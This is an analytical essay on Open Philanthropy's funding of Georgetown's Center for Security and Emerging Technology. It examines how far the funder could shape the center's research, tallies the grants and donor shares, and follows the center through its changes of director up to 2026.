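Open Philanthropy backed CSET's first director and agreed to its mission. There is no public evidence that it has told researchers what to conclude, and their work is varied enough to make close control unlikely. But Open Philanthropy decides whether to renew its grants, and people at the center may take its views into account without being asked.

A funder can shape a center in at least four ways. It can choose the mission and the founder, tie its money to particular projects, review drafts, or renew the grant only if it likes the results. CSET's promises of independence address some of these more clearly than others.

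### What CSET promised, and when

CSET made its clearest promise of independence in October 2023, more than four years after the grant. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, as saying that the center retained "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. That is a strong claim, but she was responding to a critical article, and the article does not quote her citing any rule or contract. RAND's spokesperson told the same reporter that RAND had "strict guidelines" against funder influence, which an outsider could ask to see. Baker did not mention CSET's mission, its choice of director or the terms on which it gets more money.

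In 2019, Open Philanthropy and Georgetown University both said that CSET would offer "nonpartisan" analysis, and Jason Matheny used the same word. A nonpartisan center doesn't favor Democrats or Republicans, but it could still follow a donor's instructions on every report if the donor had no interest in party politics. None of their launch statements included a pledge that Open Philanthropy would stay out of the research.

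In July 2019, Helen Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET would mostly do long research projects of its own choosing. Staff would listen to what policymakers wanted to know, then decide for themselves how to frame the question. They would also answer some urgent questions from particular agencies. Toner was describing a plan, though, and she qualified everything she said about CSET by noting that the center was six months old.

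The 2019 grant agreement may contain a firmer promise. Neither Georgetown nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published it.

CSET now has a written *Funding Policy*, which says that the center takes money from parties who respect its "intellectual independence". According to the policy, CSET's research agenda comes from questions that policymakers "and other leaders" ask and from gaps that its own staff notice. Donors are not listed, although "other leaders" could include one. The policy doesn't say whether donors may read drafts or how they decide whether to renew their funding.

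CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) goes further, stating in a passage on the center's culture that CSET was formed to take an approach "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives". This is a reasonable description of how the staff want to work, but it is doubtful as history because a funder with strong views on AI created the center.

### The mission and the founder

Open Philanthropy clearly had influence. Baker described the mission as a condition of the funding in 2021, when she told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy's trust in CSET to pursue the mission in the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to getting a larger grant. Her two statements are consistent if CSET may choose any project within a mission that its funder has accepted.

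A narrow mission would leave researchers less freedom, but CSET's publicly stated mission is broad. Its work on "emerging technology and security" has covered work visas, computer chips, robotics patents, military satellites and the training of cybersecurity workers. The mission also doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion, so a CSET researcher could decide that fears about advanced AI were exaggerated and still be working on the agreed subject.

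But the mission does affect which questions get answered. Deborah Raji and other critics wanted Washington to pay more attention to bias, misinformation and privacy. CSET has studied some harms that AI already causes, but it couldn't become a center for civil rights research without abandoning the purpose it was funded for, so someone else would have to pay for such a center. A donor with $55 million can therefore make one set of questions much better researched than another, even if every researcher is free to follow the evidence.

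The same is true of the founder, Matheny. He took dangerous technologies seriously without being told to, and his choice of colleagues shaped the center's direction more than any clause about research freedom could have.

### Money tied to projects

Think tanks often depend on project grants. A donor might pay for three reports on drones by the following June, and the researchers have to deliver them even if they find a more important subject in the meantime. General support lets the grantee decide what to study.

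When Open Philanthropy renewed its funding in August 2021, Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said in a CSET announcement that the center's model was unique among think tanks because researchers could work on the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He said experts shaped the agenda. He told The Hoya that the new grant gave the center more freedom to look for the problems that mattered most to officials, and enough time to reach insights that weren't easily available.

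The grant records mostly support what Murdick said, though "unique" is probably an exaggeration. He had good reason to be polite about a funder that had just promised him $42 million.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | To launch the center |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support, "particularly" for work on security and AI |
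| August 2021 or later | $3.33 million | A project on dual-use research in the biosciences |

Only the last of these grants paid for a named project. Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to investigate how much dual-use research there was and how risky it was, and hoped the results would better inform policymakers. Dual-use research is work that could help or harm people, such as experiments that make a virus easier to study but also more dangerous. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program and had a different grant investigator, Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Adding it to the $38.92 million gives $42.25 million, so it was probably part of the $42 million that CSET had announced.

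Taken together, the four grants come to $105.25 million, and the biology project's share is

$3.33 million / $105.25 million ≈ 3.2 percent.

Even there, Open Philanthropy funded research on a question, and no one has shown that it paid for a particular answer. A study of risky research could find less of it than people fear.

The word "particularly" in the August 2021 grant is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy may have been explaining why its AI program was paying, or it may have expected CSET to spend most of the money on AI. That expectation would have mattered only if Murdick had wanted to move heavily into another field, such as hypersonic weapons, which Toner had mentioned in 2019 as an area of great interest to the military.

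### Reviewing drafts

In the only review on record, CSET staff read Open Philanthropy's descriptions of all four grants before it published them. This gave them a chance to correct mistakes and perhaps to object to something embarrassing. It is no evidence either way about whether Open Philanthropy reads CSET's reports before they come out.

Open Philanthropy could have a role in CSET's research in at least three ways, each giving it a different degree of influence. It employs people who know AI policy well, and a researcher might reasonably ask one of them for comments, just as CSET asked fellows at AI laboratories to check its early work for mistakes. The researcher could ignore the comments. Open Philanthropy could also receive finished reports a few days early, which would let it complain about a report but not stop it. A right to approve reports before publication would let it stop them,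 and would make Baker's 2023 statement false. No public document gives Open Philanthropy any of these roles, and no former employee appears to have described one.

CSET's conflict-of-interest rules don't establish whether the funder controls the research. Employees must tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register, which it checks regularly and whenever a new project starts. If there is a conflict, the researcher may have to disclose it in the report or leave the project.

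This is a sensible way to deal with an analyst who owns shares in a chip company, but it does much less about a donor who provides most of the center's funding, because everyone at the center shares that conflict of interest. If researchers had to leave a project because they depended on Open Philanthropy, there would often be nobody left to do the work.

### The decision to renew

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its "support for, and alignment with, the future plans for CSET". CSET staff reviewed the page containing this statement, so they knew from the start that continued funding depended partly on whether Open Philanthropy agreed with the center's plans.

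This is not improper. No donor has to fund a center forever, and most would review their support after a change of director. But a promise about projects and recommendations has limits, because Open Philanthropy could respect CSET's freedom to publish anything it liked and still decline to fund its next five years.

The 2021 renewal suggests that CSET's effect on policy may have mattered to Open Philanthropy. CSET announced the new grant as a "vote of confidence" from its main funder in both its work and its "policy outcomes". Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been a risk and the second was a validation, because the center's work had started to have an effect. Neither he nor the announcement specified which outcomes had impressed Open Philanthropy.

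This is harmless if Open Philanthropy was pleased only because officials used the reports, but if it was pleased because they adopted policies it liked, CSET had a reason to produce more research that pointed toward those policies. The phrase is also slightly at odds with CSET's current statement that it does not advocate for policies. But CSET wrote the phrase in a press release celebrating a grant, and Open Philanthropy's own short description of the renewal does not mention policy outcomes.

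The length of the grants weakens this pressure. The original funding was meant to last five years, and Open Philanthropy agreed to the large renewal with more than two years left. CSET's leaders could commission a report that would take a year without worrying that the funder might dislike it and cut them off before it was finished. A center that had to request its budget every year would be much more vulnerable to this pressure. Other large donors would also help.

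Long grants don't remove the pressure, though. If a researcher proposed a paper arguing that private money has too much influence on AI policy, with Open Philanthropy as the main example, a manager about to discuss the next grant might suggest a different topic and honestly believe it was better. Open Philanthropy would never hear about the paper, so a promise from the funder couldn't prevent this. Nobody has reported anything like it at CSET, but this kind of influence would be the easiest to miss.

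### What the work itself suggests

Another way to look for control is to compare the center's work with the funder's opinions. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Open Philanthropy picked a founder who already shared many of its views. Imagine that 90 percent of the reports from a tightly controlled center would fit the donor's views, compared with 70 percent from a free center whose staff were sympathetic. If control and freedom seemed equally likely at first, a single report that fitted would change the odds of control only to

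0.9 : 0.7, or a probability of about 56 percent.

A single report that went against the donor would change them to

0.1 : 0.3, or a probability of 25 percent.

The percentages are invented, but the general point holds. Disagreement is more informative, and CSET has produced some.

Two of its projects fit Open Philanthropy's concerns closely. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. People worried about catastrophic risks pay a lot of attention to this because it might make AI improve too quickly for anyone to manage. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, described where the experts agreed, where they disagreed, and what data would help resolve the disagreements. The report treats the subject neutrally, but the choice of subject reflects an interest that CSET shares with its funder.

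The other is a program called Foundational Research Grants, which Toner has directed. CSET's own staff do most of its research, but this program pays outside technical teams. CSET's listed interests include the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and ways to keep them out of the wrong hands. It has paid the Center for AI Safety, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, to work on measuring and reducing deception by AI systems. It has also funded the Python Software Foundation to improve how people report security problems in shared code, work that has much less to do with views on AI catastrophe.

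The program did not ask applicants for a particular answer. CSET's *Call for research ideas* offered up to $750,000 per project for work on whether anyone could show that general-purpose AI systems were safe enough for their intended use. Existing methods mostly suited ordinary software or machines with one narrow task. CSET suspected that large AI models were much harder to check, but it said it would consider proposals arguing that this gap in difficulty would last, that engineers could close it, or that it did not exist.

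CSET's description of the program does not name the donor. The 2023 call limited overhead to 10 percent, the same as Open Philanthropy's current cap for universities, and required projects to end by December 2025, the last year that CSET expected its enlarged grant to cover. These details are consistent with Open Philanthropy funding the program, but they don't prove that it did. CSET's donors also include an AI safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

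Other CSET work is much harder to reconcile with the case for the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy had complained that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, yet CSET now puts a lot of effort into helping the American military use AI. Toner told ChinaTalk that the center's research on this had been useful to officials, and gave *Building the Tech Coalition* as an example. That report is about Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and the skilled staff the military needed to use it. Better-trained staff may well prevent accidents, but making it easier for armed forces to adopt AI would be an odd priority for a center controlled by a donor that feared an arms race.

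*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from September 2025, goes further in the same direction. CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 contracts for AI-related goods and services for the Chinese military. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, they found, but most went to universities and private companies outside the traditional arms industry. Two CSET researchers then argued in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had to adapt or might face a better-armed Chinese military with closer links to civilian innovation. CSET reports that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China.

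Yet CSET and Open Philanthropy had agreed that assessing technology in rival countries was one of the center's goals, so the researchers were doing what the center was set up to do. The funder's views had also changed by 2025, when its leaders thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. The Chinese military report fits that position better than it fits the warnings of 2019.

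Some of CSET's work is hard to classify as agreeing or disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's views. One CSET team has published several reports arguing that China is aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), using more varied methods than American companies do. Someone at Open Philanthropy might welcome the attention to AGI but dislike the suggestion that the main problem is a threat to American leadership. CSET's *Toolkit for Managing Biorisks from AI* covers a danger that Open Philanthropy takes very seriously, but Toner said it was meant to broaden a debate that had focused too narrowly on controlling AI models.

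A handful of reports, mostly ones that CSET's own leaders chose to promote, can't show what a typical report is like. To test this fairly, researchers would have readers who didn't know the funder's identity rate a random sample of reports against a list of the funder's published positions. They would do the same for a similar center with different donors, and look for any change in the ratings around the time of a grant renewal. Still, the examples make it hard to believe that Open Philanthropy approved each conclusion.

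### Staff who are not "AGI-pilled"

In 2025, Toner said that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled." Her remark is some of the best evidence of CSET's independence, because a donor with strong beliefs would be expected to influence hiring. Open Philanthropy had been CSET's main funder for over six years by then. If it had wanted staff who shared its beliefs, it either never asked for them or didn't get them.

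The remark could also mean that the center is a poor match for its funder. The money came from a program on the risks of advanced AI, yet Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner, pointed out that CSET had never published a forecast of AI arriving in 2027 or anything similar. Toner agreed that the center had done plenty of work on how AI improves with scale and on testing systems by attacking them, but not what she jokingly called the "OMG AGI" work. A donor mainly interested in the most extreme scenarios might feel that much of its money had gone to other research.

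But in 2019 Open Philanthropy had asked more broadly for good advice to officials over many years. Officials are more likely to trust a center that has already helped them with visas or chip supplies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said in 2023 that it funded many AI policy groups that didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Both readings of Toner's remark are therefore partly right. CSET's staff have been free to disagree with their funder about AGI, and as a result the center fits the funder's general aim of better advice more closely than the funder's particular worries.

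The center may now be moving closer to those worries. Toner said she was hiring someone to work on frontier AI and hoped to do more of it. After a strategic review, she said CSET's priorities for 2026 included the security and governance of frontier AI, the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and a new project to map scientific research.

A critic could point out that this change came under a director who used to work for Open Philanthropy. Toner attributed it instead to progress in AI. She said that a few years earlier there had been a huge gap between the systems researchers could test and the AGI people worried about, but the gap had shrunk enough for a center that relied on evidence to study the subject. Her explanation is believable, since AI had improved a great deal and other think tanks were making the same move. She also thought AI might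 stay "jagged", or very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. That would make a sudden leap in its abilities less likely, so her view differed from the donor's worst fears.

### What the two sides could publish

The grant agreements would settle the most. Georgetown signed them as the legal recipient, and it could release them with salaries and other private details removed. Readers would want to know whether Open Philanthropy can:

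- approve or reject the center's director or its yearly plans;
- see reports before publication, and ask for changes;
- stop payments early, and for what reasons;
- require particular results, as opposed to an account of how CSET spent the money.

Baker's promise would be contractually supported if the agreements give the funder none of these powers, but wrong if they let the funder approve reports.

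CSET could also name the donor behind each project, starting with its grants to outside teams. It now groups donors by how much they have given, and Open Philanthropy is the only one in the top band, $10 million or more. Anyone who wants the actual amounts has to look them up in Open Philanthropy's records.

For renewals, the useful documents would be CSET's progress reports to Open Philanthropy and the funder's internal explanations for approving the renewals. These would show whether Open Philanthropy was judging the quality of the research, its use by officials, or the policies that followed.

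These papers would not show whether researchers had been afraid to propose a report. Finding that out would take an independent, anonymous survey asking current and former researchers whether they had ever dropped a topic or softened a conclusion because of a donor. The survey would also have to ask staff at think tanks with many funders the same question.

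## Whether the center depended on Matheny, and what the later grants show

When Open Philanthropy made the grant in 2019, it warned that it would have to "reconsider" its support for CSET if Jason Matheny left. The warning concerned key-person risk, the danger that a project fails or changes course if one individual leaves. Open Philanthropy thought that leadership mattered even more than usual at a new organization.

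Under the warning, Open Philanthropy could reconsider its support and still decide to continue. It did not say publicly that it could cancel the rest of the five-year grant, so the warning mattered most for any money after the first $55 million. Matheny left after 26 months, so the question of whether to continue came up probably much sooner than either side had expected.

### Matheny's departure and the renewal

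In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in general support. Matheny still ran the center, and the foundation again mentioned him and his intelligence career in its short description of the grant. It gave no end date for the money and did not explain why CSET needed it with three years of the first grant left. The most likely reason is growth, since the founders had planned for 35 staff and the center had more than 50 by that summer.

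Two months later Matheny joined the Biden White House. FedScoop reported that he would hold three posts on technology and national security. Joel Hellman, the Walsh School's dean, told staff that Matheny had made CSET "a major player" in its field in just a few years. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, became interim director.

By August, Murdick was director rather than interim director, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a further $38.92 million for the center over three years. The published description, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, doesn't say who was running the center. Open Philanthropy had named Matheny in both earlier descriptions, but this one, the first after he left, doesn't mention him. Open Philanthropy apparently never explained publicly how it had reconsidered its support, and the renewal is the only visible result.

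| Director | In charge | New money from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | January 2019 to March 2021 | $63 million |
| Dewey Murdick | March 2021 to September 2025 | $42.25 million |
| Helen Toner | Since September 2025 | None apparent in public records |

About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's money for CSET came after Matheny left, which is good evidence that the foundation was not funding the center only because of him. It could also support both him and CSET, since it later gave RAND large grants while he was running RAND.

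Still, Matheny's departure was a fairly easy test. He took a government job of the sort CSET was supposed to prepare people for, rather than leaving over a quarrel or for a company. There he could use the center's research and hire its staff, as he did with Ben Buchanan. In some ways he may have been more useful to CSET in the White House than at Georgetown. If he had left in the summer of 2019, when the center was six months old and still looking for a machine learning expert, Open Philanthropy would have had a much harder decision.

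His successor also made it easier. Murdick had been on the founding team, and in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) he recalled "those early planning sessions in 2018". Open Philanthropy already knew him and had praised his qualifications in 2019. It would have had more to reconsider if Georgetown had hired a stranger with different plans.

The renewal talks may also have begun before Matheny left. Agreements of this size take time, and CSET announced in August that Open Philanthropy had "just completed" the agreements with university officials. But even if Matheny started the talks, the foundation had five months after he left to slow them down or shrink the grant.

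### Why the totals differ

CSET's $42 million figure almost certainly combines the August general support with the $3.33 million biology grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that the biology grant followed its August support, and both ran for three years.

The totals in circulation differ mainly in which grants people count.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $97 million | The first $55 million and the announced increase of $42 million |
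| $101.92 million | The first grant and both general support grants of 2021 |
| $105.25 million | All of these and the biology grant |

The $97 million that has appeared in the press leaves out the $8 million from January 2021. It can't be the full amount, because CSET said at the time that its total funding now exceeded $100 million. CSET might have reached that figure by counting other donors, but two later sources point to the missing grant. CSET (2023) put Open Philanthropy alone in a band for donors of $100 million or more. And in 2022 someone editing EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, changed the size of the increase from $42 million to "more than $50 million", citing the foundation's grants database. The three later grants come to

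$8 million + $38.92 million + $3.33 million = $50.25 million.

The best figure for Open Philanthropy's support is therefore $105.25 million.

### Did the center's budget grow?

Dividing each grant by its length suggests a modest raise. The first came to $11 million a year and the August 2021 grant to

$38.92 million / 3 ≈ $13 million a year,

or about 18 percent more.

This comparison is misleading, though, because Open Philanthropy meant the new money to "augment" the old. If CSET had spent both grants on their original schedules, it would have had about $24 million a year while they overlapped. It evidently planned to spread the money out, since it said the combined funds would cover 2019 to 2025. Over those seven years the average is

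$105.25 million / 7 ≈ $15 million a year,

which is over a third more than the founding grant provided.

The lower figure is more believable given the size of CSET's staff. CSET had 63 full-time employees in 2023, so $15 million a year would be about $240,000 per employee, and $24 million would be about $380,000. Either amount would have to cover data, translation, student assistants and overhead as well as salaries, and some of the budget went to outside teams through CSET's *Foundational Research Grants*. CSET does not appear to publish yearly accounts showing its actual spending.

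The higher spending helps explain the early renewal. At $15 million a year, $55 million lasts about three years and eight months rather than five. The center spent less while still hiring, so the money would have lasted somewhat longer, but CSET could not have kept a staff of 50 until early 2024 on the first grant alone.

### How far CSET relied on one funder

In November 2019, within a year of the center's founding, the Hewlett Foundation became its first large donor other than Open Philanthropy. It gave $2 million over 24 months for a program on AI and cybersecurity, in which researchers would study how AI might help attackers and defenders and how accidents could happen in cyber operations. The grant came to $1 million a year, one-eleventh of what Open Philanthropy was providing.

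By the end of 2023, CSET listed a dozen other donors. It published ranges instead of exact amounts, so any estimate of their share is rough. The table adds up the low ends and the high ends of the ranges separately.

| Range | Donors other than Open Philanthropy | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $6 million | 3 | $3.0 million | $18.0 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 2 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
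| $200,000 to $499,999 | 4 | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 2 | under $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | 1 | under $0.1 million | under $0.1 million |
| Total | 12 | $4.8 million | $22.4 million |

With $105.25 million from Open Philanthropy, its share was between

105.25 / (105.25 + 22.4) ≈ 82 percent

and

105.25 / (105.25 + 4.8) ≈ 96 percent.

The true share is probably nearer the top of the range, since it would be 82 percent only if all three of the largest other donors, including Elon Musk's foundation, had given the full $6 million. The share must have been even higher in 2021. Politico was fair to describe the center as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy.

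CSET therefore depended far more on Open Philanthropy's funding than on Matheny. Murdick could take over from Matheny immediately because he already worked at the center, but no other funder was ready to replace $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy had warned about losing Matheny, but its 2019 list of risks did not mention the center's reliance on a single source of money.

In its report for 2024, CSET lowered the threshold for its top donor band from $100 million to $10 million, so the donor list no longer shows that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million. CSET may have wanted to make the top band reachable for other donors.

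### What the renewal rewarded

Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons for its August 2021 grant. CSET gave a fuller explanation, but it had an incentive to present the renewal as a reward for success.

Its announcement offered several kinds of evidence:

- CSET had published more than 120 reports.
- It had grown to more than 50 full-time staff.
- Former staff had taken jobs in Congress, at the White House and elsewhere in government, as well as at Stanford University.
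- Current staff held fellowships in Congress and the executive branch.
- Government bodies and other think tanks had cited its research.

Some of these are better signs of success than others. A staff of 50 shows that CSET could hire, which is hard for a new organization, but the funder's money paid for that staff. The number of reports measures effort. Officials might have ignored half of them, and a short data brief counts as much as a study that took a year.

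The jobs in government matter more, because training people for them was one of CSET's three original goals. But many of the founding team had government careers before they joined, so some of the staff who went into government might have done so anyway, as Matheny certainly could have.

The citations are the best evidence that people outside the center found its work useful, although some came from organizations with ties to Matheny or Open Philanthropy. Matheny had served on the National Security Commission on AI, and Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for a New American Security. Both cited CSET. Citations by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the American Enterprise Institute are harder to explain by personal ties, but even these show only that someone read a report and found it worth quoting.

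### Was it a "validation"?

Murdick told The Hoya that the new grant was a "huge tangible validation" of the center's work. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any evaluation of CSET that supports this claim. Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy comes closest, but he cited the center only as an example while explaining a strategy, and he wrote the essay while Matheny was still in charge.

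Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also recommended CSET as one of four organizations in a report on protecting humanity's future. Its researcher John Halstead last updated the report in December 2020, three months before Matheny left, so it is not evidence of how the center did without him.

Several things besides good results could explain the renewal. The center had grown faster than its first grant allowed, and without more money it would have had to shrink. Open Philanthropy had already put $63 million into it, and letting it decline would have wasted much of that. Ending support soon after the center's founder joined the White House would also have looked odd. The people involved also knew each other well, since Toner had worked for the foundation and Muehlhauser had handled its first two grants to CSET.

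However, in 2021, five months after Murdick took over, Open Philanthropy promised the center three years of mostly unrestricted money, when it could have given him a small grant for a year and watched how he did. This suggests that it had no serious doubts about him or the center. It is fair to call the grant "validation" if that means the funder was pleased.

It is too strong if it means that the original bet had been proven right. After two and a half years, nobody could check whether officials would be better advised about much more powerful AI systems, and many well-received reports on visas and computer chips would not have settled the question.

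### The center under Murdick

Murdick ran CSET for about four and a half years, twice as long as Matheny. His tenure is a better test of whether the center depended on Matheny than the renewal is, because a center could win a grant on its founder's reputation and then decline.

By its own count, CSET published reports at a faster rate after the renewal. It had published more than 120 by August 2021, or about 48 a year since it opened, and over 250 by the end of 2023, or about 56 a year after the renewal. CSET may not have counted the same way each time, but there is no sign of a sharp decline. In 2023 its staff also testified to Congress or similar bodies eight times and gave more than 300 briefings.

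CSET also stuck to Matheny's plan. In 2023 its research lines on competition, the workforce and how China acquires foreign technology, plus a project on AI and cybersecurity, roughly matched his three original streams. It had added work on how to test AI systems and how the military could use them. Matheny had expected the center to move beyond AI after about two years, and it did under Murdick, when the biology grant arrived. The achievements Murdick highlighted in 2023 included a study of risky virus research around the world, which that grant probably funded.

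The risk of depending on Matheny was that the center would fail or change course without him, and neither had happened. But Matheny had chosen most of the people who kept it on course, and he had helped write the plan they were working on. By hiring well he had made himself easier to replace, so CSET's success without him was partly his doing.

### New leaders since 2025

Murdick left in 2025, and Toner became interim executive director on 2 September. CSET said she had helped set its long-term priorities and led a technical grant program worth several million dollars. She was the second director in a row to come from the founding team.

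CSET still called Helen Toner its interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Her title is now Executive Director on both CSET's staff page, *Helen Toner*, and Georgetown University's page of the same name. She therefore seems to have the job permanently, though neither page gives a date for the change.

Toner used the handover to review CSET's strategy. CSET had described its work in 2024 as spanning nine research areas, and after the review she set four priorities, including more attention to the security and governance of the most advanced AI. This is a bigger change of direction than the one in 2021, when the founder left. But a new director with seven years' experience of a center is likely to have ideas about what it should stop doing, and CSET may also have had less money, so the change doesn't show that CSET had depended on Murdick.

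The center also brought in outsiders. Cara LaPointe, the new director of analysis, had led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy and co-founded an institute on autonomous systems at Johns Hopkins, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. She leads the analysis team, which includes most of CSET's researchers.

In October 2025 CSET set up an advisory board with six members. According to CSET, they include:

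- Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls;
- Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit who now works in venture capital;
- Michael Howard, the chief operating officer of a public pension fund with about $73 billion;
- Joel Meyer, a former homeland security official who leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

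Of the other two, Lauren Bedula works at a security consultancy and Sarah Sewall works at IQT, which invests in technology for national security. None of the six has a stated connection to Open Philanthropy. The board could make the center less dependent on any one director, since more people with standing in Washington now know the center and can vouch for it. But the board's role is to advise, and CSET gives no indication that it can choose the director or approve the budget, so it would not protect the center if the money ran out. Meyer's seat also gives CSET a tie to a company whose products and regulation CSET studies.

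### Paying for the center after 2025

Open Philanthropy's known grants were supposed to last through 2025. Murdick had started preparing for this two years earlier, when he said that CSET would spend 2024 "diversifying our funding and research". The Hewlett Foundation's next known grant, in October 2024, was $275,000 for one year, compared with $1 million a year in 2019.

CSET's list of 2025 donors does not include Open Philanthropy under either that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving. This does not prove that its support ended, because CSET could still have been spending money from the large commitments Open Philanthropy made in 2021. However, there is no public sign of a new grant, and the founding donor's share of the budget may be falling for the first time.

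Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, were CSET's two largest donors in 2025, each giving at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $999,999. In 2023 a critic of Open Philanthropy compared its network with one Schmidt had built, and CSET now has ties to both. Richard Danzig, whose report had helped Open Philanthropy make its case in 2019, gave a small sum.

This list doesn't show whether CSET has replaced its earlier funding. The minimums of the ranges add up to about $2.4 million for 2025. CSET separately lists Falls and Google.org as having each given less than $10 million in total, so all the 2025 donors together could have given at most about $24 million. The center's earlier budget of roughly $15 million a year falls between those two figures. If the gifts were near the minimum, CSET would need savings, a new grant from Coefficient Giving or deep cuts.

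The center may already have shrunk. It had 63 full-time staff in 2023, and in an autumn 2025 interview, summarized in CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*, Toner spoke of a "50-person team". She was probably giving a round number, and she didn't mention cuts.

By the same method as before, Open Philanthropy's share of the center's funding over its whole life is still between 61 and 93 percent. The new donors make CSET less dependent on one couple's fortune, but several of them sell the technology it writes about. Besides Google.org, the 2025 donors include Apple, the defense companies Leidos and Forterra, and Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on the export controls that CSET's analysts study. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, far too little for its loss to matter to the center. Losing Google.org's gift of $1 million or more would matter, because the center has to raise $15 million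 a year.
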